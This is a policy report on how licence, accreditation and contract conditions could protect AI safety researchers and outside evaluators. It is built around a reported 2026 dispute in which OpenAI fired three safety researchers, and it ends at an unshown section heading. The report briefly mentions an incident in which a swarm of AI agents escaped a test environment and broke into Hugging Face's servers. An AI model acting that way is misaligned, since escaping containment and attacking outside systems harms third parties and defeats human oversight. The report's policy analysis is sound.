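# Licence, accreditation and contract conditions that protect AI safety staff and independent evaluators

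## Who would be protected, from what, and by which conditions

Licence, accreditation and contract conditions are duties that a company or a tester accepts in return for permission to operate, official recognition or public money from a government. A government could use these conditions to protect two groups that assess whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are dangerous. Safety staff are employees or contractors of an AI developer whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its models. Independent evaluators are people or bodies outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices.

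Safety staff and independent evaluators both depend on the company they scrutinise. The developer pays the safety researcher's salary and usually decides how much the evaluator may see. This dependence matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define these companies by training compute and revenue. One of them, OpenAI, had a dispute in the autumn of 2026 that involved both staff and evaluators.

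### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on teams responsible for safety or for making models follow human intentions, according to National Public Radio's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). Two of them had also investigated the summer's most serious incident, in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work on their own for long periods) got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later let two safety nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. METR evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical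 contact for it.

OpenAI has given only general reasons for firing the three safety researchers. On the first day it told AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Eight days later it wrote on X that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said that its work required a high degree of trust (Associated Press, published by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*) but has not published details.

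The fullest account of what happened inside the company is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful while revealing less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal leak investigation. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt had been chief scientist at Redwood that summer, and METR had contracted him to help read the Hugging Face logs. He denies leaking anything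 to The Information. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI summoned Balesni, Korbak and Wang to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

The researchers responded publicly on 8 October with posts on X and a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, including its Safety and Security Committee. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that he was told only verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says that in his exit call the company objected to his speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He had shown Greenblatt a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose written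 reasoning humans cannot read. By his account, he had removed company secrets from it and OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Wang's case, by her account, has little to do with evaluators. OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

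OpenAI has a stronger case than its short statements suggest. A developer has a real interest in keeping its model designs secret, and at least one rival sets a similar limit. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. Disappearing messages also make it very hard to check afterwards what two people told each other. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though that was not its only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The three had also been publicly criticising their employer for weeks. Korbak wrote on X on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that it allowed him to say so. This is some evidence against the view that OpenAI simply punishes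 speech, although the company could have tolerated the criticism for a time and then lost patience.

OpenAI has given no specifics publicly, and it had itself assigned Korbak to the organisation he says he lost his post for contacting. It says it agrees with the letter's recommendations: continued work with outside researchers, models whose behaviour humans can still monitor, and open discussion between safety researchers inside and outside the company. Balesni calls the dismissals "pretextual", meaning that the stated reason hides the real one, but he has since also considered a more ordinary explanation, that suspicious and exhausted people may have run the investigation badly. The pretext remains unproven, and no one outside the company has seen proof of the alleged mishandling.

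Officials have mostly looked into related questions rather than the dismissals themselves. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar promised on the first day to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. The Federal Trade Commission has opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, though its scope was unclear when the dismissals became public. California has since sued OpenAI. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and he accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents from his investigators. He is suing on grounds of public nuisance and unfair competition. In a reply quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says he has singled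 it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. None of this establishes why three people lost their jobs, and the October news reports mention no lawsuit by the three, no settlement and no official finding.

### Harms to staff

The October dispute involves several grievances that a rule-maker would need to treat separately, because a rule that addresses one may not address another.

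The familiar danger is retaliation for a disclosure, in which an employer dismisses, demotes or otherwise harms someone for taking a warning to the public, an authority or a board. Employers can also threaten such harm in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, could keep nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned) only by signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Its writers, who advocate stronger protections, add that the law offered him little help. This is the best established of the staff cases at OpenAI, because the threat took the form of an agreement and the company retreated from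 it. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (printed by VentureBeat), complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

Retaliation becomes much harder to establish once the employer alleges a leak. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what information. Aschenbrenner disputes the charge and says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He has also pointed to a memo he wrote about security and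 to his refusal to sign the staff letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign. The blogger thezvi summarised this version in *OpenAI #8*, warning that it was one side of the story and observing that OpenAI had not answered it after more than a week. The 2026 case is closely similar, as both involve contact with outside researchers, an accusation of leaking and no public details, but the similarity does not show that either unproven accusation is false.

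Safety staff can also lose their jobs for work that is not ordinarily called whistleblowing. For example, a company might remove someone for warning in a meeting that a launch is unsafe, even though giving such warnings is her job. Warnings given as part of a job are duty speech, which some whistleblower laws do not clearly protect. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and that the ground was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because objecting is a large part of the job and almost any dismissal of a diligent safety executive will follow some recent objection. Sayidali and colleagues concede that almost no one can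 prove the firing was retaliation. If Korbak's account is right, his complaint also concerns duty speech, since talking to METR was his assignment and he disclosed nothing against the company's wishes.

A company can also close or shrink a safety team without singling anyone out. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to keep future AI systems safe if they became far more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then shut the team down and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Later that year Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked at OpenAI on the safety of artificial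 general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at nearly any intellectual task). He did not think people had coordinated their departures. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* quotes him as saying they were "individually giving up".

Reassignment can have a similar effect. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from frontier models, to a job focused on AI reasoning. The company told CNBC that he would continue to do core safety work, in a story NBC Los Angeles ran as *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. But a former senior employee said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that, at a certain point, Madry had been the only person in a safety-focused role with any power. Nobody disputes that the team closed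 or that Madry moved. The dispute is over whether safety work suffered, and the head count cannot settle it because it rests on one critic's estimate. A ban on retaliation is little use in such cases because no worker can point to a concern that the company punished her for raising. A government would need a rule about the safety function itself, such as a minimum budget for it or a duty to notify a regulator before closing the team.

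### Harms to evaluators

Independent evaluators are not employed by the developer, but they can lose access to its models, logs and staff. Without that access, they can study little more than any customer can. Korbak says he warned colleagues at OpenAI during the Hugging Face inquiry that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outsiders could not view its intellectual property. The company eventually allowed what the Journal called a limited inquiry. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) said that the company may have limited the independent audit.

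A developer can also control what evaluators publish. In October OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with embedded evaluators from METR and Redwood. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who have access to a developer's systems and staff similar to an employee's. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Readers outside the company cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassment.

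Non-renewal leaves less evidence, because the developer can let an agreement run out without having to give anyone a reason. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far this is only a fear, and OpenAI says it remains committed to third-party evaluators and will soon announce further collaborations.

Legal threats are the remaining danger. A developer might sue an evaluator for breach of confidence, or accuse it of entering computer systems without permission. The reports on the 2026 dispute describe no such suit, but the suspicion that fell on Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, illustrates how one could begin. Evaluators need confidential material to do their work, so they become natural suspects whenever it leaks.

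How a company treats its staff can also harm an evaluator that keeps all its formal rights, because much of what an outsider learns comes from employees who explain where to look. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and The Hans India quotes Wang's worry that employees will not dare tell auditors what is going on. Korbak and Wang both have an obvious stake in the claim, and no one has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that would test it. But it is plausible that fear would keep employees from talking to evaluators, and that is a reason to consider protecting staff and evaluators together.

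### Three instruments

A licence is permission to do something that would be illegal without it. A bar, for example, needs a liquor licence to sell alcohol, and a condition of that licence is that the bar does not serve children. Licences give a government so much leverage because an owner who breaks a condition can lose the whole business.

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an evaluator is competent and impartial. To accredit a laboratory that tests drinking water, for example, assessors examine its methods and equipment, and whether clients can pressure its analysts. In many cases a laboratory without accreditation may still test water for anyone who asks, but a public authority will not rely on the result. Accreditation therefore gives the tester a reason to meet the standard, but it affects the company being tested only if another rule requires that company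 to use an accredited tester.

A procurement condition is a duty that a supplier accepts to win or keep a government contract. For example, a school district might hire a bus company on condition that every driver passes a background check. A company that dislikes the condition can turn down the contract and still work for other customers.

### The parts of a condition

A condition has five parts, whether it is in a licence, an accreditation or a contract. The table shows typical examples of each part for the bar, the laboratory and the bus company, though details vary from place to place.

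| Part | Bar's liquor licence | Water laboratory's accreditation | School bus contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | The licence holder and the bar staff | The laboratory and its analysts | The bus company and its drivers |
| What it forbids | Serving alcohol to children | Letting a client influence a result | Using a driver who has not passed a check |
| Who checks | Police and licensing inspectors | Assessors from the accreditation body | The school district |
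| What the sanction is | A fine, suspension or loss of the licence | Suspension or loss of recognition | Withheld payment or an end to the contract |
| Who can change it | The legislature, or the licensing board within its powers | The bodies that write the standard and run the scheme | The two parties, or the district alone at the next tender |

Each part would have mattered in the OpenAI case. A condition that protected "employees" would have covered Korbak, Balesni and Wang but not Greenblatt, who worked for one nonprofit and was under contract to another.

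It is harder to decide what the condition should forbid. A ban on dismissing staff for raising safety concerns might not have helped here. OpenAI maintains that it dismissed nobody for that, and the reason Korbak says he was given verbally, the manner of his contact with METR, might well fall outside the ban. A condition that protected communication with an evaluator would fit the dispute better, but it would need an exception for genuine secrets. The three had been raising concerns about new model architectures that could make AI systems harder to understand or control, and architecture is also what developers most want to keep confidential. An exception for architectures, like the one in Anthropic's arrangement with METR, would leave staff unprotected on the subject that worried these three most. A partial answer would be to name a recipient, inside a regulator or an accredited evaluator,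 to whom staff may disclose even secrets. Korbak asks only for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

The three sent their letter to bodies that belong to OpenAI. When the company set up the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, many of its members came from the board, VentureBeat reported. Board members can act on a complaint, but they also answer for the company's commercial success. After OpenAI's board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, an investigation examined his conduct. Employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. An outside checker would need a confidential channel as well as evidence. In the October case, the researchers say they received nothing in writing, and the disappearing messages are presumably gone. A duty to give written reasons for dismissing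 safety staff would provide the checker with at least some written evidence.

Suspending a developer's licence or ending its contract may deter the next dismissal, but it does not restore a researcher's job or pay. A government that wants both to deter retaliation and to remedy the harm has to provide for both, for instance with a fine for the developer and reinstatement or compensation for the employee. For an evaluator, the equivalent of reinstatement would be restored access, or permission to publish what the developer held back.

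Who can change a condition may matter more than its wording. On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding access for third-party evaluators. OpenAI can revise that promise without anyone else's agreement, so within a month the three could worry that it might go back on it. OpenAI says it has not abandoned the commitment. Repealing a condition in a statute takes a legislature, though federal law on the same matter could displace a state's condition, which is known as pre-emption.

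### Which instruments exist for AI

No AI developer in the United States appears to need an operating licence. The nearest equivalent is in a bill that Representative Pramila Jayapal put forward on the day the dismissals became public, which would require every AI company operating in the country to obtain a public charter, Common Dreams reported. Until such a law passes, no regulator can threaten to revoke a frontier developer's permission to operate. Congress or a state would have to create a licence before a regulator could attach conditions to it.

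Accreditation is at an early stage. Recent US laws and bills call an evaluator that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems an "independent verification organisation". The outside work at OpenAI in 2026 did not depend on any such status, and METR and Redwood saw the Hugging Face records because OpenAI let them.

OpenAI and other leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Two days after signing, OpenAI fired the three researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, treats this sequence as evidence against self-policing. But two days is too short for the accord to have changed anything at OpenAI, so the firings are poor evidence about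 its effects. The better objection is that the accord is a voluntary pledge, not a licence or accreditation scheme. President Trump described it as "morally binding", and a company that breaks it has no licence to lose.

Public agencies already have contracts to buy AI systems from some of the same developers. An agency that wanted to protect safety staff or evaluators could start by adding a clause to its next purchase contract, and the developer would have to decide whether to accept the clause to make the sale.

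## The case for conditions on a developer's licence

An operating licence would give a government more power over a developer than a purchase contract does, because a developer that lost its licence would have to stop work. Supporters of licensing want governments to have that power because they fear harms that nobody could undo or compensate for afterwards. A licence could also require developers to protect the employees who look for those harms. Few people have proposed this. Proposals to license AI developers set conditions on computing power, testing and security, but mostly leave out employment.

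### The licensing proposals

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework in 2023 that included licences for advanced AI models. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, listed it among the calls for licensing and described how a licence might work. He would have regulators attach conditions to the data centre, the training of a model and its release. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. The holder would have to secure the model against theft, test it regularly and monitor it once customers were using it. Smith lists no protections for the people who run those tests, and he mentions none in his short description of the senators' framework. In September 2026, Blumenthal and Hawley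 pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the advocacy group ControlAI sets out a more detailed plan, in which an independent agency led by commissioners from both parties would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). Cloud companies and data centres above a set computing speed would need a second, and anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need a third. A board of experts could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. To get a training licence, a developer would have to present plans for managing risk, including shutdown procedures. But it would not have to protect the employees who carry out those plans if they report that the plans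 are failing.

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in autumn 2026, calls on Congress to create a licensing system before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. It warns that Anthropic's spending commitments, reportedly at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, would give the company strong reasons to keep going even if its safety staff advised it to stop. It also proposes independent evaluation, liability and financial backstops. Senators have meanwhile been negotiating a federal power that resembles licensing. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

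Some of these plans could make matters worse for safety staff. Smith suggests that licence holders run insider-threat programmes, which look for employees who might leak or steal, and ControlAI would let the regulator set insider-threat standards. These measures have a good purpose, since a hostile government might steal a powerful model. But a developer under such a condition would have a legal duty to investigate leaks and no matching duty to treat suspects fairly. Safety researchers who talk to outsiders are likely suspects, as they were in OpenAI's leak investigation of September 2026. A government that imposed only the security condition would give employers more power in such disputes.

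### Why a licence might do more than a lawsuit

The best argument for adding staff protection to these plans is that the other conditions depend on it. A regulator would judge a licence holder largely by its test results, incident reports and risk plans, and safety staff produce most of these. Smith notes that most machine learning expertise is in companies and universities and that the federal government lacks it, so officials would often be unable to redo the work. If a developer can remove a researcher who reports a bad result, the regulator may never see it. Outside evaluators would catch some omissions, but they too rely on staff to tell them where to look.

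A lawsuit over a dismissal also comes late. By the time a court hears the case, the researcher has lost her job and the model she objected to may have been on sale for a year. Money can compensate her, but it does not make the people who decide on the launch reconsider her objection. A licence could require the developer to tell the regulator before it removes its safety lead, so that the regulator can ask why beforehand.

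Licence conditions can also address companies that neglect safety without wronging any particular employee. No court hearing one person's claim would order a developer to set up a safety team, give its head the authority to object to a launch, or pay for the computing power that the team's tests need. A licensing authority can require all of this in advance, as bank and nuclear regulators do for some functions they consider essential. It can also require notice before a developer closes or shrinks a team, a change that usually gives the team's members no legal claim. It can inspect without waiting for a complaint, which matters when staff are afraid to complain or have signed settlements.

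Hawley has lately supported a different approach. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to build reasonable safeguards against hacking by AI agents. Hawley says that this would give companies "every incentive to keep their products safe". If he is right, a developer would keep its safety staff out of self-interest, and a licence condition would add little. He may well be right about ordinary hacking, where the victims can sue and their losses can be valued in money. The argument is much weaker for a disaster too large for the company ever to pay for. The Common Dreams piece points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay after the event. Managers under pressure to launch may also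 give little weight to a lawsuit that is years away.

### A model condition

The licensing proposals offer no wording for a staff condition. The table drafts one, in the five parts that any condition has.

| Part | Model condition |
|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Every employee or contractor whose work is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the developer's models, whatever the job title |
| What it requires and forbids | The developer keeps a safety function with a named lead, who may take objections to the board, and with a budget of money and computing power that the licence states. It does not dismiss, demote or otherwise harm anyone for a safety concern, including one raised as part of the job, or for authorised contact with an evaluator. It gives written reasons when it dismisses safety staff. It gives the regulator 30 days' notice before it removes the safety lead or the main contact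 for an evaluator, closes a safety team, or cuts a team's budget by more than a quarter. During that time it may suspend a person on full pay and lock her out of its systems |
| Who checks | An inspector at the regulator, who can read confidential files and interview staff in private |
| What the sanction is | An order to restore the person or the budget, then a daily fine, then a block on new releases, and finally suspension of the licence |
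| Who can change it | The legislature can change the protections, and the regulator can change the numbers after public consultation. A developer and an employee cannot waive the condition by contract |

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak in 2026 would have triggered several of these terms. He was the company's main contact for METR, so OpenAI would have had to notify the regulator 30 days before dismissing him. It could have locked him out of its systems on the day it became suspicious, so the notice period would not have required it to give a suspected leaker continued access. It would then have had to state in writing what he had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. If it had written that, the inspector could have asked whether the company had authorised the contact. If OpenAI had instead shown the inspector that he passed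 on secrets, the dismissal would have stood, and the public would at least know that someone outside the company had seen the proof.

The condition would not resolve every version of the case. Some of the researchers under investigation had used disappearing messages, so an inspector might find that neither side could prove what the researchers had told outsiders. The drafters would have to decide who loses when the evidence is missing. Ruling against the developer in such cases would protect honest staff but also give a real leaker a reason to delete messages. One answer is to have the developer provide a recorded channel for staff to talk to evaluators, and to put the burden of proof on the developer only for conversations held there.

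A ban on dismissals would not have helped the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company closed in May 2024, because they resigned. But if the licence had stated the 20% share of computing power that OpenAI had promised the team, an inspector could have checked the company's usage records before anyone resigned. OpenAI would also have had to give notice before closing the team. The regulator could still have accepted the company's plan to spread the group across its research if OpenAI had named the people who would take over the work and kept the budget intact. However, the regulator would need to revise the fixed share often, because 20% of a fast-growing supply of computing power could soon be more than a safety team can use.

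### How much a developer would fear each sanction

A condition protects nobody if the developer would rather pay for breaking it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's safety lead objects to a launch, and that dismissing her would avoid a ten-day delay costing $2 million a day. The developer would save $20 million by dismissing her. The expected cost of a sanction is its size multiplied by the chance that the developer actually suffers it. On money alone, the developer will keep her only if that expected cost is more than $20 million.

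| Sanction | Cost if it happens | Chance of it happening | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal claim by the safety lead | $3 million in damages and legal fees | 20% | $0.6 million |
| Fine of $1 million a day for 60 days | $60 million | 50% | $30 million |
| Suspension of the whole licence for 30 days | $3 billion in lost revenue | 0.1% | $3 million |

On these figures, only the daily fine would deter the developer. The suspension would cost 50 times as much as the fine, but its expected cost is a tenth of the fine's because the developer does not expect the regulator to impose it. The developer has reason for doubt, since a month's suspension would cut off all of its customers, perhaps including hospitals and government offices, over the treatment of one employee. The developer would go to court, and its customers would complain to politicians. A 60-day suspension would cost twice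 as much, but the regulator would probably be even less willing to order it.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1% chance of suspension. If the developer put that chance at 1%, the expected cost would be $30 million, the same as for the fine, and at anything above about 0.67% it would exceed the $20 million gain. A cautious board might also weigh a small chance of a ruinous loss more heavily than its expected cost. So the threat of suspension deters little only if developers are nearly certain that the regulator will never carry it out. That certainty seems plausible after one dismissal, but less so after a company has closed its whole safety function.

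The usual reply is to give the regulator sanctions that rise in severity. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), pictured these as a pyramid with persuasion and warnings at the base, penalties further up, and loss of the licence at the top. In the invented case, the regulator could order the developer to restore the safety lead, fine it for each day it refused, and then block the one model she had objected to. A 30-day block would cost $60 million at the same $2 million a day. If the developer put the chance of a block at 25%, that would add $15 million to the expected cost. The block would also remove the benefit the developer hoped to gain by dismissing her. A regulator that had already tried the milder sanctions could more easily defend a full suspension in court, so developers would have more reason to believe the threat.

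Fines of this size are not unusual in current proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. The bill would impose penalties of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At $2 million a day, the 60-day fine in the illustration would have an expected cost of $60 million, three times the gain from the dismissal.

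### The registration duty in the FRONTIER bill

The registration requirement in the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the closest thing in Congress to an operating licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. Under section 4(k), a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it had filed a disclosure statement with an Under Secretary of Commerce and paid a fee. This would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, over three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI.

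The statement is closer to an ordinary business registration than to a licence. The developer gives its names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and renews the statement every year. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a truthful and complete statement, and the statement contains nothing about safety staff. A developer that operates without a statement would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of what even the smallest company under this duty spends on AI in an average year.

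A court order might worry a developer more than the fine. Section 4(j) lets the Attorney General ask for an injunction to enforce anything in section 4, including the registration duty. A developer that refused to file could face an order to stop operating until it did. Congress could add a staff condition to the registration duty with a fairly short amendment. The registration statement could name the safety lead, give the safety function's budget and list every dismissal of safety staff in the past year. For registration to work as a licence, the Under Secretary would also need the power to reject a statement from a developer that had broken the condition.

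Other parts of the FRONTIER Act would affect safety staff indirectly. Each large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its internal governance practices, and comply with it or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. A developer that promised in its framework to protect safety staff would have to keep that promise. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and might try to make the promise compulsory, but developers would argue that Congress had not authorised employment rules. An independent auditor would report every year on how the developer empowers the senior staff who carry out the framework. The auditor might notice that a company had sidelined its safety lead, but the bill does not specify how much authority that person must have and does not ban retaliation.

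The July bill leaves out the whistleblower protections that its sponsors had included in their discussion draft of June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft lists them in its table of contents, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes them as protections for employees.

The government also could not use the bill's strongest power to protect staff. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A dismissal alone would not meet that test. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways of making companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.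 According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill that sets a similarly high threshold and further protects developers by allowing only a federal judge to order a suspension. Neither bill would give a regulator the intermediate sanctions needed to enforce a condition protecting staff.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues summarise in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They describe changes concerning state laws, incident reporting and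 AI systems that help to build new models, but do not mention staff.

### Costs for rivals, managers and colleagues

Smith warns that complex or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. A new developer, unlike a large one, cannot spread the cost of lawyers and a safety lead over billions in revenue. This is a good objection to a licence with a low threshold, such as ControlAI's training licence, which starts at a tenth of the computing power set in the FRONTIER bill and has no revenue test. It is much weaker against a duty that begins at $1 billion of spending, because any company that spends that much on AI can afford a safety lead.

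Incumbents could also benefit by helping to write the conditions. MeriTalk reports that Hawley has rejected any role for AI companies in writing the industry's rules. Anthropic's draft gives his position some support, since the company is proposing when the government may stop it. But the draft would also require developers to test their models and have outsiders evaluate them, so it is more than an attempt to escape regulation.

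Managers would probably object most to the notice period, because AI research changes quickly and a team that makes sense now may not in six months. The model condition limits the delay by applying only to a few posts, to closures and to large cuts, and by requiring notice rather than permission. Avoidance is a harder problem, because a developer that finds it difficult to shrink a safety team has a reason to keep the team small from the start. A minimum budget would prevent this, but the regulator would have to know how much safety work is enough, and experts disagree on that.

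A staff condition could also protect people who do their jobs badly. An employee who expects a poor review might raise a safety concern just before it, and her manager might then keep her on to avoid an investigation. The model condition leaves the developer free to dismiss her for poor work, so a company with honest records should win a dispute, but it would still have spent time on its defence, and her colleagues might suffer in the meantime. When OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, it said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. If such an accusation is true, the company needs to separate the two people at once, so the model condition allows suspension on full pay. At an assumed salary of $600,000, 30 days of suspension would cost about $49,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, even if most of the dismissals turn out to be justified.

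### Limits in American labour law

A state licence condition that protects staff could conflict with federal labour law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs unions, strikes and collective bargaining at most private companies, and it overrides state and local rules that interfere with them. In *Golden State Transit Corp. v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), a taxi company asked the city to renew its franchise, a form of licence, while its drivers were on strike. The city made renewal conditional on the company settling the strike by a certain date. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because Congress had left employers and unions free to put economic pressure on each other, and the city's deadline interfered with that freedom.

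But states can set minimum standards for employment. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Massachusetts* (1985), the Court upheld a state law that required health insurance policies to include certain mental-health benefits, even when a union had negotiated the policy. It reasoned that such standards apply to union and non-union workers alike and neither encourage nor discourage collective bargaining. Two years later, in *Fort Halifax Packing Co. v. Coyne*, it upheld a Maine law that required severance pay when a company closed a large plant. In 2024, in *Restaurant Law Center v. City of New York*, a federal appeals court upheld a New York City law that bars fast-food chains from dismissing workers without just cause or a genuine economic reason.

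Most of the model condition resembles these minimum standards. The ban on retaliation and the duty to give written reasons would apply to all safety staff, whether or not they had a union. The safety budget and the notice to the regulator mainly concern how a company controls danger. The greater legal risk is in how a state enforces the condition. If safety researchers went on strike over a dismissal and the state refused to renew the developer's licence until the company settled with them, the state would be repeating what Los Angeles did. It could avoid this by having an inspector decide whether the developer broke the rule and never making the licence depend on a settlement. Federal law also already forbids retaliation against workers who jointly protest about their working conditions, so a state must generally leave those cases to the National Labor Relations Board.

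Congress does not face this limit, because it can make exceptions to its own labour law. But Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a federal agency would need new legislation before it could run an approval scheme for AI models. They also advise lawmakers to define what right a developer has to keep developing a model, and when that right begins. The definition would affect the sanctions in a staff condition, because a company with a legal right to its licence can usually demand notice and a hearing before the government revokes it. Hearings take time, which is another reason for a regulator to rely on fines and limited blocks.

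States would face a further obstacle if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Section 9 would bar new state rules on catastrophic risk that require developers to obtain registration or other approval to develop or release a model. A state could still enforce an ordinary ban on retaliation that covers all employers, but it probably could not attach the ban to a licence for AI developers. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of the month, so it is unclear whether those laws would include a state licensing requirement.

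## The case for licensing and accrediting evaluators

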